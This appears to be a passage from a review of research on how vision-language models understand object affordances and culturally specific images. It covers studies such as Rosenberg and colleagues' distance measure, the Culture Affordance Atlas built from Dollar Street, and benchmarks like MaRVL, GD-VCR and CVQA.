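A rival explanation is embodiment. The psychologist James Gibson, who developed the idea of affordances, held that people perceive them directly as they move through the world. If that is the only way to acquire such knowledge, captions cannot supply it. Rosenberg and colleagues cite studies in which infants, and children who gained their sight late, learned about objects by moving and seeing them from different positions. These studies show that movement helps people learn, but not that it is necessary. The paper also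 cites contrary evidence that blind people who have never seen colours organise them much as sighted people do.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If caption writers leave out the obvious, someone could pay them to include it. If the knowledge requires a body, better captions won't help much, and a model would need to learn from something like a robot or a simulated world.

To test the first explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues compared two collections of image-text pairs, Conceptual 12M from across the web and RedCaps from Reddit, with WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Each collection has about 12 million pairs. They chose 40 affordance words from a longer list that included "allow", "use" and "path", and paired them with 40 emotion words that are about equally common in ordinary English. Affordance words made up 48% of the matches in Conceptual 12M, 44% in RedCaps and 64%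 in WikiHow, so they were only slightly less common than emotion words in the captions. Single words are a crude measure, however, because a caption may mention a "path" that nobody could walk along.

They also looked at how sentences used these words. The figures are WikiHow's rate minus the captions' rate, in percentage points:

| Feature | Conceptual 12M | RedCaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You" or "your" in the sentence | +90.4 | +93.2 |
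| Command | +12.9 | +1.1 |
| Word used as a verb | +11.7 | −6.3 |
| Purpose, as in "to open" | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| Possibility or advice, as in "can sit" | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Place, as in "walk through the door" | −3.5 | −9.1 |

The use of "you" is the only large difference, and most of it is probably due to genre, since WikiHow tells readers what to do while a caption describes a picture. Novels and encyclopedias would presumably also fall far below WikiHow. A gap of 93 points means that at least 93% of the WikiHow sentences contained "you" or "your", which is surprisingly high because many instructions begin with a verb.

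Other results in the paper also count against the idea that models fail because captions don't address a "you". Models did fairly well on questions about what "you" would feel in the scene. Their language networks were also trained on far more text than captions, and that text may well include how-to guides. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the differences as modest and say that sparse training data alone can't explain the gap. They suggest fine-tuning a model on text that addresses someone in the scene, which would test the idea much better than counting words.

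None of this work measured COCO. Its captions describe photographs of strangers, so they probably rarely use the word "you", and an auditor could easily count how often they do. Linking any shortage to a model's behaviour would be harder. LLaVA 1.6, one of the 18 models, descends from an assistant trained on instruction data that GPT-4 wrote from COCO's captions and bounding boxes, but the study didn't examine what that data contributed.

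### Newer models and the question they answer

More recent tests suggest that some apparent failures come from an unclear question. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, on computer-generated pictures of 19 objects with a moving part. Each model had to choose which of five motions, such as pushing or pulling, a robot should apply. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%, while answering "pull" every time would have scored 53%.

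The models' answers made more sense than their scores suggest. For a camera, the expected answer was "push" because the scoring was based on its button, but the models described how to pick the camera up. When Sattigeri named the part in the question, accuracy rose to between 68% and 95%. Claude Fable 5 went from 37% to 89%, and GPT-5 from 47% to 95%.

A follow-up, *GroundBench* (2026), suggests that the improvement may come from the words in the prompt rather than the pictures. Sattigeri tested three OpenAI models on the same 19 objects, with and without the pictures. GPT-5 did no worse without them, so it could have got its answers from the word "button" alone. When the prompt marked the part's position but didn't name it, GPT-5 scored 53%, no better than always answering "pull". GPT-4o mini was less accurate without the pictures in one condition, so not every model relied on the words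 to the same extent.

Nineteen objects are too few to rank models. With the part named, GPT-5 scored 95% in the first study and 68% in the second, a five-object difference that may come from the wording of the prompt. These tests also concern buttons and doors, where one answer is expected. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people's descriptions of whole scenes on models from late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still have the affordance gap.

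An auditor can apply two checks from this work by rerunning the test without the pictures and reading a sample of wrong answers to see what question the model was answering. Some of the distance that Rosenberg and colleagues measured could likewise come from people and models interpreting the same instruction differently.

### Whose answers count as human?

Of the 2,043 people in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, 1,902 were in the United States, 69 in Britain, 63 in Canada, and three each in Australia, Ireland and New Zealand. All spoke English. An HCD of zero therefore means that a model's answers are as close to those of a mostly American group as the group members' answers are to each other.

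Participants' cultural backgrounds could easily affect their judgments about affordances. Suppose a photograph shows a room with a clean rug and one hard chair. Someone who grew up sitting on the floor might choose the rug. If all ten participants chose the chair, a model that suggested the rug would score worse, even if its answer was sensible. The instructions for the sitting task may have made participants more likely to choose the chair, because they used a couch and a straight-backed chair as examples of places to sit. People in different countries also use the same objects differently, so the problem extends beyond sitting.

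Studies with other participants don't compare cultures. For *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) paid 25 people to judge which of 15 actions a person could perform on objects mentioned in 2,368 short contexts, with three judgements for each. According to the paper's demographic chart, 36% of them were from Russia. Sitting on something was one of the three actions the annotators agreed about least, and would be a natural place to look for cultural differences.

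However, the method makes such differences hard to find. Adak and colleagues selected annotators partly by how well they matched known answers, reviewed their work in ten rounds and corrected what they considered mistakes. They didn't analyse the answers by country. The models they tested are also old. On yes-or-no questions without worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 41% from text alone, and the best model that also received pictures scored 45%. Random answers scored 18%. CLIP, which scored how well each action matched the pictures instead of answering questions, reached 61%.

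*J-ORA* (2025) tests how well models understand objects in Japanese dialogues for robots. The models mostly listed simple uses for objects, such as putting books on a shelf or taking them off, and left out more complex ones, such as using the shelf to improve the look of a room. The test is in Japanese, but it doesn't show whether Japanese people would list different uses than other people would.

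HCD could be used to compare cultures. An auditor could have equal numbers of people in two places describe the same pictures, then score the model against each group and the groups against each other. Suppose people in Chicago score 0.15 against people in Jakarta, while a model scores 0.05 against Chicago and 0.30 against Jakarta. The model's answers are then twice as far from the Jakarta answers as the Chicago answers are. Translation would add some distance, so the auditor would also need to compare original and translated answers from the same people.

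### Asking a model to play someone else

Asking a model to answer as a person from each of several countries can be misleading, though an auditor might do it because recruiting people there is expensive. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026), a study that used COCO photographs, illustrates the problem. It corrects an earlier version that used seven prompts to ask a model for objects and their uses, including prompts to answer as a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user. The answers shared so few words that the earlier version claimed more than 90% of a scene's description depended on context.

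It measured overlap by dividing the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words across the two. "Couch to sit on" and "sofa to sit on" share three of five words, so their overlap is 0.6, although they mean the same thing. An empty answer has no words to share, so its overlap is always zero.

Of 3,213 readable answers, 363 contained no objects, and 307 of those came from the chef prompt, which asked about cooking. The empty answers affected 2,037 of the 9,244 comparisons, and the software counted each of those comparisons as complete disagreement. Without them, average overlap rose from 0.095 to 0.121, which is still low, so empty answers explain only part of the low overlap. The prompts also asked about different things, and a chef asked about cooking will naturally list different objects from a guard asked about security.

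Farzulla withdrew the 90% claim and ran a fairer test on 48 other COCO photographs. Two models did the same task as an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional and a wheelchair user, naming three visible objects and a use for each. Farzulla also reworded the whole prompt and repeated each request with a different random seed, to see how much the answers varied when the role didn't change.

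| Average distance between answers after changing | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| The wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| The random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |

For Qwen, changing the role made about 0.015 more difference than rewording the prompt, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.030. For LLaVA, changing the role made less difference than rewording. These averages cover only the photographs for which all 16 answers were usable, 37 for Qwen and 32 for LLaVA.

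The test probably understates how much a role can change a model's answers. Changing the role altered only a few words of the prompt, while rewording altered most of it. The prompt also told the models to give an ordinary use when the role suggested none. None of the roles was a nationality. But any audit that uses role prompts needs to compare the effect of changing the role with the effect of rewording the prompt, because otherwise it can't show that the role changed the answers more than rephrasing would.

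Farzulla also distinguishes the uses a model reports from affordances, which are the uses an object offers a particular person. In the earlier data, the model described a dining table as a surface for meals and work in its ordinary role, and as a barrier in its security role. Nobody checked whether the people in question could use the objects in these ways. For a wheelchair user, that would mean checking things like the table's height and the space around it, preferably with someone who uses a wheelchair.

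Empty answers are a problem for HCD too. Rosenberg and colleagues list refusals among the possible causes of scores above 1, alongside invented details and other serious errors. Refusing to say where a stranger should sit is a different fault from recommending a seat that isn't there, so an auditor should count refusals and empty answers separately before calculating any distances.

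## Labelling objects by their use across cultures

*Culture Affordance Atlas*, a project led by Joan Nwatu at the University of Michigan, starts from an activity and identifies the objects people use for it, rather than starting from an object and identifying what someone could do with it. The project uses Dollar Street's household photographs. Objects used for sleeping under the label "bed" include a bed in a French home with an income of $14,573 a month, a charpai (a frame strung with rope or webbing) in a Nepalese home with $172, and a straw mat in a Malawian home with $39.

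One object can also serve several purposes. A household in Togo uses charcoal as cooking fuel, while one in Malawi uses it to clean teeth. Bowls appear in pictures of washing clothes, washing hands, preparing food and serving it.

### When a pot counts as a refrigerator

DeVries and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some Dollar Street pictures labelled "refrigerator" from poorer homes show pots and pans that people use to keep things cool. The Atlas separates an object's name from its use. The cooking page on its website, the University of Michigan's *Human Universal 3*, lists "storing perishable food" as a function, and clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators can all be grouped under it.

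Labelling objects by use can distort tests of models trained on COCO, which has a "refrigerator" category. Suppose an auditor runs a COCO-trained detector on 100 pictures that Dollar Street labels "refrigerator" from rich homes and 100 from poor homes. All the pictures from rich homes show real refrigerators, and the detector finds 95. Only 60 of the pictures from poor homes do, and it finds 54 of those. By Dollar Street's labels, the detector scores 95% for rich homes and 54% for poor ones, a gap of 41 points. On real refrigerators alone, it scores 95% and 90%.

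Both gaps are valid. The small one reflects how well the detector recognises refrigerators, and the large one reflects how well it finds where a family keeps its food. An auditor should report both, because leaving out the pots would hide that the detector is nearly useless for finding food storage in many poor homes.

### How the team relabelled Dollar Street

The relabelling took seven steps:

1. The team dropped 21 subjective topics, leaving 270 of the original 291.
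2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short sentence about what each topic's object does. The team then removed the object's name, which left descriptions such as "object that provides a place to sleep".
3. LLaVA wrote a caption for each picture.
4. GPT-4 received the caption and the function, and named the object that both referred to. For a "bed" picture with a caption about a straw mat, the answer should be "straw mat".
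5. The team spot-checked the object names and rewrote 1,458 of them by hand, including those where the models had found nothing.
6. Three people in each of seven countries (China, Ethiopia, India, Nigeria, Romania, Russia and the United States) judged whether the function descriptions fitted 30 pictures per country.
7. The team matched functions to objects within seven areas of life that the anthropologist Donald Brown considers universal, such as cooking, hygiene and healing. They then looked for a published source for each pair.

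The resulting Atlas has 367 entries linking 46 functions to 288 objects. About 98% of the references come from eHRAF, a database of ethnographic writing, and 89% of the entries have only one reference. A reference shows only that people somewhere use an object in that way, so the claim that the family in the photograph does too still relies on Dollar Street's original label.

The 21 judges approved 90% of the descriptions, with rates ranging from 87% in Nigeria to 97% in Romania. The usual chance-corrected measure of agreement was only 0.27 overall, but it can be low even when judges mostly agree, if nearly every answer is "yes". The Romanian judges, for example, answered "no" only three times out of 90 and were unanimous on 27 of 30 pictures, yet scored −0.03.

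A bigger limitation is that the judges checked only the function descriptions, and the team reports no accuracy figure for the object names. Approving "an object that provides a place to sleep" for a picture labelled "bed" is fairly easy, but deciding whether the object in it is a charpai or a bench is harder.

### Using models to find what models miss

The object names depend heavily on LLaVA, because GPT-4 received LLaVA's captions without the pictures. If LLaVA labelled a charpai as a bench, GPT-4 could not correct it. The original LLaVA's instruction data also came from COCO's captions and bounding boxes, so a gap in COCO could carry over into labels meant to reveal such gaps.

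The manual corrections probably caught blank names much more often than plausible wrong ones. Blanks are easy to find, and the team rewrote them, but a wrong name such as "bench" would go uncorrected unless it happened to be in a spot check. The 1,458 corrections amount to about 4% of Dollar Street's images.

The models' mistakes also affect the Atlas's estimate of how often Dollar Street's labels differ from the objects pictured. GPT-4o compared the topics with the new object names and found a mismatch rate of 38.25%. (The paper first describes this as an average share of images across topics, but later as the share of topics affected. The first seems more likely.) Many of these mismatches must be cases like the straw mat, where the label correctly gives the object's use. Others may be LLaVA's errors.

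For comparison, Gustafson and colleagues' Indonesian annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels in their part of Dollar Street. If that were the true rate for the whole collection and the models caught 90% of the real mismatches, they would have to flag 27% of the good labels by mistake to reach 38.25%. This calculation shows how much the result depends on an error rate that nobody has measured. It doesn't show that the models were that inaccurate, because the two studies used different pictures and asked different questions.

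Other projects have the same difficulty. *Crossroads of Continents* (2024) also uses models to extract cultural artefacts from pictures, including Dollar Street's, and keeps those that often occur with a particular country. This filter removes random errors, but it can't recover objects that the models never recognise.

An auditor could measure the problem by randomly sampling a few hundred pictures from each income group and asking people from the region to name the objects without seeing the models' answers. Comparing the two sets of names would show whether the models are less accurate for poorer homes, where errors in the Atlas matter most.

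### Are the Atlas's rare objects in COCO?

The team took the 100 objects that appeared least often in its new labels and looked for them in the class lists of seven datasets. The matching software ignored differences such as capitals and plurals, and treated names as matches if they were at least 80% similar.

| Dataset | Classes | Rare objects found, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
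| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
| Dollar Street | 291 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| YFCC100M (artefacts) | 325 | 1 |
| GeoDE | 40 | 0 |

COCO's two are the toilet and, it seems, the potted plant. The paper's detailed table lists only the toilet for COCO, but a separate list includes "potted plant", which is a COCO category. Neither object is culturally specific, so on this test COCO's class list includes none of the distinctive objects that the Atlas was meant to reveal.

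GeoDE is balanced by region but covers none of the rare objects, because its makers asked for the same 40 kinds of object everywhere. A collection made this way can have 1,000 beds from every region and no charpais. Open Images has a class list that covers 61 of the rare objects, but far more of its pictures come from the United States than from India. An auditor therefore has to measure regional balance and object coverage separately.

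Coverage also depends heavily on the number of classes in a dataset. GeoDE could have covered at most 40 of the objects, even if every one of its classes had matched one. Open Images has the best coverage, but only about one in 325 of its classes matched a rare object, compared with one in 40 of COCO's.

The 100 objects aren't a good sample of the world's neglected household goods. They were selected because they were rare in labels written by models, so an object that LLaVA never recognised could not appear. Thirty-four of them are missing from all seven datasets. These include the charpai, the bindi, the clay stove and tooth powder, but also the panty liner, the LED light, the laundry pod and shaving foam. The paper treats the 34 as evidence that datasets leave out culturally specific things, but only some of them are culturally specific.

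Some objects are counted as absent because of how names are matched. A dataset with the class "stove" doesn't get credit for "charcoal stove", "clay stove" or "stone stove", because the names differ too much. The paper's notes acknowledge this but say that using the general word would lose detail. That seems right, since a label that covers both gas and charcoal stoves can't show which kind the pictures contain. Matching can also overstate coverage. The Atlas lists "river" as a place for bathing, so Open Images gets credit for its "river" class whether or not anyone in the pictures is bathing.

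The test provides little information about what is in COCO's photographs. LVIS, a second set of labels for the same photographs, has a much longer list of categories. It covers 28 of the rare objects, including chopsticks, kettles and baskets, while COCO covers 2. This difference comes entirely from the category lists.

The captions aren't limited to a fixed list of words. "Van" is one of the 100 objects, and the test counts it as missing from COCO, but one of the captions for the garage photograph uses the word. An auditor could search all the public captions for the 100 names in a few minutes. The search would undercount the pictures that show these objects, because caption writers leave things out and may have called a charpai a bed. But it would show much better than the class list which words a captioning model could have learned from COCO.

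### Searching by function instead of name

The team also tested whether describing an object's use helps CLIP with pictures of poorer homes. For each of the 270 topics, they compared text that names the object, such as "This is a photo of a dishwasher", with text that describes its use, such as "This is a photo of an object that cleans dishes and utensils".

They first used CLIP to score how similar each picture was to its text, and grouped the pictures into nine income bands. The score rose with income at a slope of 0.004 when the text named the object and 0.002 when it described the object's function. These slopes are probably increases per band, in which case using functions reduced the difference between the poorest and richest homes from about 0.03 to 0.016.

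The second test measured recall. For each topic, the team subtracted recall for lower-income homes from recall for higher-income homes, then calculated how much this gap shrank when they searched by function. The median reduction was 6 percentage points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. With SigLIP 2, it was 11 points. (One passage gives this as "11%", but the paper's summary of its findings calls it percentage points.)

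Half the pictures here count as "lower-income". *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024), an earlier study of prompts that mention language, location or income, makes the same division, at $685 a month. A smaller gap between the two halves doesn't guarantee an improvement for families living on $50 a month.

It doesn't guarantee an improvement for anyone, in fact, because overall recall fell when the team used functions alone. An invented example shows how both results can occur together:

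| Recall (all numbers invented) | Higher-income homes | Lower-income homes | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object name | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Function | 34% | 20% | 14 points |

The gap has shrunk by six points, but the search is worse for everyone. An auditor who reports a smaller gap should also give recall for each group.

The dishwasher shows what can go wrong. The paper prints five pictures that CLIP scored highly for each text, with their Dollar Street topics and monthly incomes:

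| "Dishwasher" | Score | "An object that cleans dishes and utensils" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing dishes, $5,343 | 0.34 | Dishwashing brush, $722 | 0.34 |
| Dishwasher, $3,916 | 0.33 | Hair brush, $5,343 | 0.34 |
| Doing dishes, $5,237 | 0.32 | Toothbrush, $1,681 | 0.34 |
| Dishwasher, $3,344 | 0.32 | Cooking utensils, $963 | 0.34 |
| Dishwasher, $1,385 | 0.32 | Cooking utensils, $19,671 | 0.34 |

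The search by name returned three pictures from the right topic, and the search by function returned none. CLIP seems to have processed "cleans" and "utensils" separately, rather than as a description of something that cleans utensils. The search by function did return pictures from a wider range of incomes, but that means little when the pictures show the wrong objects, such as hairbrushes.

One of the five apparent failures is arguably correct. A dishwashing brush cleans dishes, but the scoring counts it as wrong because its topic isn't "dishwasher". The experiment searches by function but scores the results against labels that mostly name objects, which probably makes these searches look less accurate than they are. A fairer test would accept any picture of something that serves the function. The Atlas has the information for such a test, but the test would be only as reliable as the Atlas's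 object names.

Searching by function also found pictures that searching by name had missed. These included unusual stoves and couches, and ways of getting water in Burundi, Malawi, Myanmar and Colombia, in homes with incomes between $40 and $143 a month.

Combining an object's name with its function worked better than using the function alone. With texts such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", the slope for similarity fell to −0.0002, practically flat. Recall rose markedly for the lower-income quartiles and dropped slightly for the higher ones. The team describes this as eliminating the disparities, but a flat slope for average similarity doesn't mean that a search finds poor families' belongings as often as rich families', because recall also depends on how the other pictures score.

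The experiment lacks a control for text length. The combined texts are longer than the names alone, and any extra words might make CLIP's scores less sensitive to an object's typical appearance. The team could have added an equally long phrase unrelated to use, such as "a dishwasher that someone has photographed at home". If that also flattened the slope, the description of the object's function would not be the cause.

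### Does an object's use depend on the body or on culture?

The Atlas equates an object's functions with its affordances, but researchers disagree about what determines affordances. In *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, Malo and Prié (2024) describe one tradition that measures affordances against people's bodies, mostly in laboratories, and another that studies them as part of social life. They find that the two traditions' results are hardly comparable and that the term has no agreed definition.

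The first tradition has more exact results. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes an experiment in which William Warren asked tall and short people which steps they could climb. Tall people said they could climb higher steps, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided step height by leg length. Both groups judged a step climbable if it was less than 0.88 times their leg length.

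Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, reports the same pattern for gaps. Large and small people judged that they could walk straight through a gap if it was at least 1.16 times as wide as their shoulders. When they walked, they began to turn their shoulders when the gap narrowed to 1.3 times shoulder width. For shoulders 40 cm wide, those limits are about 46 and 52 cm, and for shoulders 50 cm wide, they are 58 and 65 cm. Warren also secretly raised the floor behind a viewing screen, which made gaps look wider relative to the viewer's eye height. People then judged narrower gaps to be passable, as the theory predicted.

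In *Cultural Affordances*, Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) distinguish two kinds of affordance. Natural ones depend on a person's abilities and on regular features of the surroundings. For example, an unpaved road lets someone who can walk go for a trek. Conventional ones depend on shared expectations, so a red light is a signal to stop only for people who know the rule. The paper treats both kinds as cultural, because people learn many of their abilities from others.

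If people's answers depend on their bodies, people of the same build should give the same answers wherever they live, and dividing by a body measurement should remove most of the differences between groups. If the answers depend on culture, people of the same build should still differ according to what they have learned to do.

They may both be right, but about different questions. *Impaired Affordance Perception as the Basis of Tool Use Deficiency*, a study of people with Alzheimer's disease, notes that a bowl, a jam jar, a shoe or a safety helmet can all scoop water from a brook, though hardly anyone keeps a helmet for that purpose. A person's body and an object's shape limit how the object can be used, and custom determines which of those uses people adopt. An auditor could test this by showing a straw mat to people in several countries and asking both "Could you sleep on this?" and "What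 is this for?" Answers to the first question should depend more on age, build and health, and answers to the second more on where people live.

The Atlas doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between the two views, because its photographs come without body measurements. Body size probably doesn't explain why a French family has a bed and a Malawian family has a straw mat, but the reason may be income rather than culture. The French family's income is more than 370 times as high, and the Malawian family might buy a bed if it could afford one. Comparing homes with similar incomes in different countries would help to separate the effects of custom and poverty. If well-off Nepalese families still sleep on charpais, the cultural explanation becomes much stronger.

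*Cultural Affordances in AI Perception* (Neemeh, 2019) describes affordances as arising from both the surroundings and the agent's bodily capacities. A model has no body, so a question such as "Where could you sit?" is incomplete without a description of the person sitting. An auditor testing cultural knowledge should specify the person's build and mobility and keep them constant while varying the place and the custom. Otherwise, a model whose answer assumes a frail person will recommend the chair over the rug, and the auditor may mistake that for a Western bias.

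## Testing how models read culturally specific images

A model can recognise what a photograph shows without knowing what it means to the people who live where it was taken. For example, it may identify a straw mat but not know that guests should take their shoes off before stepping on it. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on heritage sites in the Philippines, takes this distinction from CulturalVQA, an earlier set of questions about culturally specific pictures. In these terms, Dollar Street mainly tests recognition.

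Testing this knowledge takes pictures whose meaning depends on where they come from, and people with local knowledge to write the answers.

### What the main tests involve

*Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Fangyu Liu, Emanuele Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaRVL, a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs, written in Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. One true statement in Tamil is that more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull in one of the two pictures. The pictures show jallikattu, a bull-taming event at an Indian festival.

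For each language, five native speakers listed things from their own culture in 18 areas of life, such as musical instruments. The team asked for things people commonly see, to exclude unusual items from folklore, and kept those that more than one person had named. Other native speakers found the photographs, and professional translators wrote the statements. About 21% of the resulting concepts are missing from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories.

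Each statement is true of two pairs of pictures and false of two others, so a model that ignores the pictures can't do better than 50%. Native speakers who checked a sample got 96% right. Models from 2021 did far worse than on a similar English test, but the two tests differed in their objects and photographs as well as their language. A model that reads Tamil well can count yellow shirts around a bull without recognizing jallikattu, so a low score may reflect poor Tamil rather than poor cultural knowledge.

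*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models can work out what is happening in a scene. Its dataset, GD-VCR, has 328 images, mostly stills from Western, East Asian, South Asian and African films and television. Annotators looked for events that happen everywhere but look different from place to place, such as weddings, funerals and festivals. People familiar with each region then wrote 886 questions and their correct answers in English, and software added three wrong answers to each question. For example, one question about a South Asian still is why a certain person looks so happy, and the correct answer is that two of the others are getting married.

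Local people also wrote the questions for CVQA and CulturalVQA, both from 2024. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes how CVQA's annotators, from 28 countries, chose pictures they considered culturally relevant. They then wrote questions with four possible answers, in English and in their own language. One picture shows youtiao, a Chinese fried dough stick, and the question is what food it is. CulturalVQA is meant to test more than this kind of recognition. For the same picture, that could mean asking what people usually drink with youtiao.

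*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) summarises the two tests' 2024 results. On CulturalVQA, models did better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink. On CVQA, they did worse in local languages than in English, even when the subject was local.

Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, built GlobalRG, which has two tasks. In the first, a model searches 3,000 pictures from 50 countries for one of 20 things found in every society, such as breakfast, funerals or head coverings. The results should be correct and come from many places. Bhatia and colleagues measure the spread with entropy:

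$$\text{diversity@}k = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the top *k* pictures that come from country *i*. Five pictures from five countries score 1, and if two of the five share a country, the score is 0.83. (The paper prints one minus sign too many and describes a different divisor, but its results for the top five fit this version.)

CLIP scored 0.94 for countries and 0.67 for regions. The collection has three pictures of each thing from each country, so five relevant pictures drawn at random would score about 0.98 for countries and 0.77 for regions. CLIP's country score is therefore high mainly because the collection is evenly balanced across countries.

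Bhatia and colleagues also looked at the pictures themselves and found similarities that the country counts did not show. The breakfasts were mostly eggs, sausages and toast, and many of the brides wore white, whichever country the photograph came from.

In GlobalRG's second task, the model must mark a named object, such as a molinillo (a Mexican whisk), in a picture. Models did much better on objects from North America and Europe than on those from East and South-East Asia, although Canada is the only country in the North American group, with 26 objects.

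| Test | What counts as culture | Who wrote the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaRVL | Common things that several native speakers named | Professional translators, all native speakers |
| GD-VCR | Weddings, funerals, festivals and similar events | People familiar with the region |
| CVQA | Whatever local annotators thought relevant | The same annotators |
| CulturalVQA | Clothing, rituals, food and drink, and knowledge about them | Local annotators |
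| GlobalRG, searching | 20 things found in every society | Nobody: a researcher checked web search results |
| GlobalRG, marking | Keywords from a database of cultural facts | People from the country |

### A comparison that involves COCO

Yin and colleagues tested three models on GD-VCR. VisualBERT was first trained on COCO's captions, and ViLBERT on the much larger Conceptual Captions. Both were then trained on questions about mostly Western films. The third model, BERT, received only the text.

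| Images from | BERT, text only | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | People in Britain and the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western countries | 37.1% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 33.5% | 54.9% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 34.3% | 47.5% | 59.7% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 35.5% | 45.5% | 50.2% | 83.1% |

BERT's scores hardly vary by region, so the questions were about equally hard to guess from their wording. The regional differences must come mostly from how well the models used the pictures. VisualBERT scored 27 points higher than BERT on Western images but only 10 points higher on East Asian ones.

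The model trained on COCO had larger gaps. Its accuracy was 16.8 points lower for Africa than for the West, while ViLBERT's was 7.5 points lower. Yin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of images in Conceptual Captions helped ViLBERT. This is plausible, but the two networks also have different designs, and the gap for East Asia was similar for both models (18.9 and 17.1 points). The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that COCO's narrow selection matters. A fair test would train the same network design on each collection separately.

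The British and American participants did nearly as well on South Asian and African scenes as on Western ones. With only 40 questions per region, small differences could be due to chance, but outsiders could clearly answer most of the questions. GD-VCR therefore tests whether a model can interpret unfamiliar-looking scenes, such as weddings, more than whether it has knowledge that only local people share.

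COCO also limited the questions, because annotators had to refer to objects that a COCO-trained detector had found and boxed. They could ask about a person or a bowl, but the detector would not have boxed a wedding drum or a palanquin.

### Bias from the language model

A Western skew in a model's answers doesn't have to come from its pictures. Ananthram and colleagues investigated whether it could come from text that the language model learned from before anyone connected it to an image network. They define Western bias as a ratio:

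$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{score on Western items}}{\text{score on East Asian items}}$$

A model with a bias of 1 does equally well on both, and one with a bias of 2 does twice as well on Western items. They used three tasks:

- Naming objects in Dollar Street photographs.
- Answering multiple-choice questions. Most Western questions came from A-OKVQA, which uses COCO photographs, and the East Asian ones came from CVQA.
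- Choosing the emotion that a work of art evokes. English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators had labelled the same works, so the "right" answer depends on whose labels one uses.

They call the first two tasks objective and the third subjective. The art task includes a set of works that one group of annotators found positive and the other negative. A model can't match both groups on these works, so the ratio shows which group it tends to match.

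Ananthram and colleagues first tested six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. On each task, more than 90% of the results showed a Western bias. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

Those models differ in too many ways to show what caused the bias, so the researchers built six of their own using LLaVA's method. All six used CLIP's image network and drew on LLaVA's original training data, including its instruction samples about COCO photographs. Three used Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English, and three used Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Both language models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 trillion tokens. For each language model, one version used the original English captions and instructions, one used a machine translation into Chinese, and one used half of each.

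With Chinese prompts, replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan 2 reduced the bias on questions from 1.50 to 1.17 for English-speaking countries against China, and from 1.29 to 1.16 for the wider regions. The changes were larger for art:

| Bias on the art task | Llama 2 | Baichuan 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All works, English prompt | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| All works, Chinese prompt | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Works with opposite reactions, English prompt | 3.45 | 2.71 |
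| Works with opposite reactions, Chinese prompt | 2.47 | 1.23 |

With English prompts, keeping the pictures, captions and prompt the same and changing only the language model reduced the bias. This reduction was significant only for art, not for the two objective tasks.

The bias also depends on the captions used in training. When the models trained on half English and half Chinese captions, the order reversed, with a bias on all works with English prompts of 2.65 for Llama 2 and 3.40 for Baichuan 2. Chinese in the language model's training text therefore doesn't guarantee a less Western answer to a question in English. Ananthram and colleagues suggest that bilingual captions tie each language more closely to its speakers' point of view.

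The researchers also decoded the networks' internal values into the nearest words. The Llama 2 version's decoded words were English even when it wrote fluent Chinese, while the Baichuan 2 version's were a mixture of English and Chinese. The Baichuan 2 version's words were also closer to the reasons Chinese-speaking annotators had given for their choices. This supports the idea that Baichuan 2 draws on associations from Chinese text instead of just translating its answers.

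Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, describe how expectations from text can override a picture. In one example, a picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing". It may write "volleyball" because text about beaches makes that word likely. Fang and colleagues selected the cases where a model gave the same wrong answer with and without the picture. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B still confirmed 93% of the time that the correct answer was in the picture, but it rejected the false alternatives only 16% of the time. The study wasn't about culture and used small models, but expectations learned from English text could likewise lead a model to describe a sari wrongly even when it recognises it.

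### Can one still blame the image-caption data?

In the comparison by Ananthram and colleagues, models trained on the same pictures and captions still differed in bias, so a Western skew in an assistant's answers isn't enough to show that its image-caption data is the cause. An auditor who suspects COCO would have to train the same language model on different image-caption data, or at least show that the skew persists with another language model.

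The study doesn't rule out the image-caption data as a source of the bias either. The researchers never varied the pictures or CLIP's image network, and the less biased models still had ratios above 1. Translating the captions into Chinese made no consistent difference on the objective tasks, but captions written from scratch by Chinese speakers might have had more effect.

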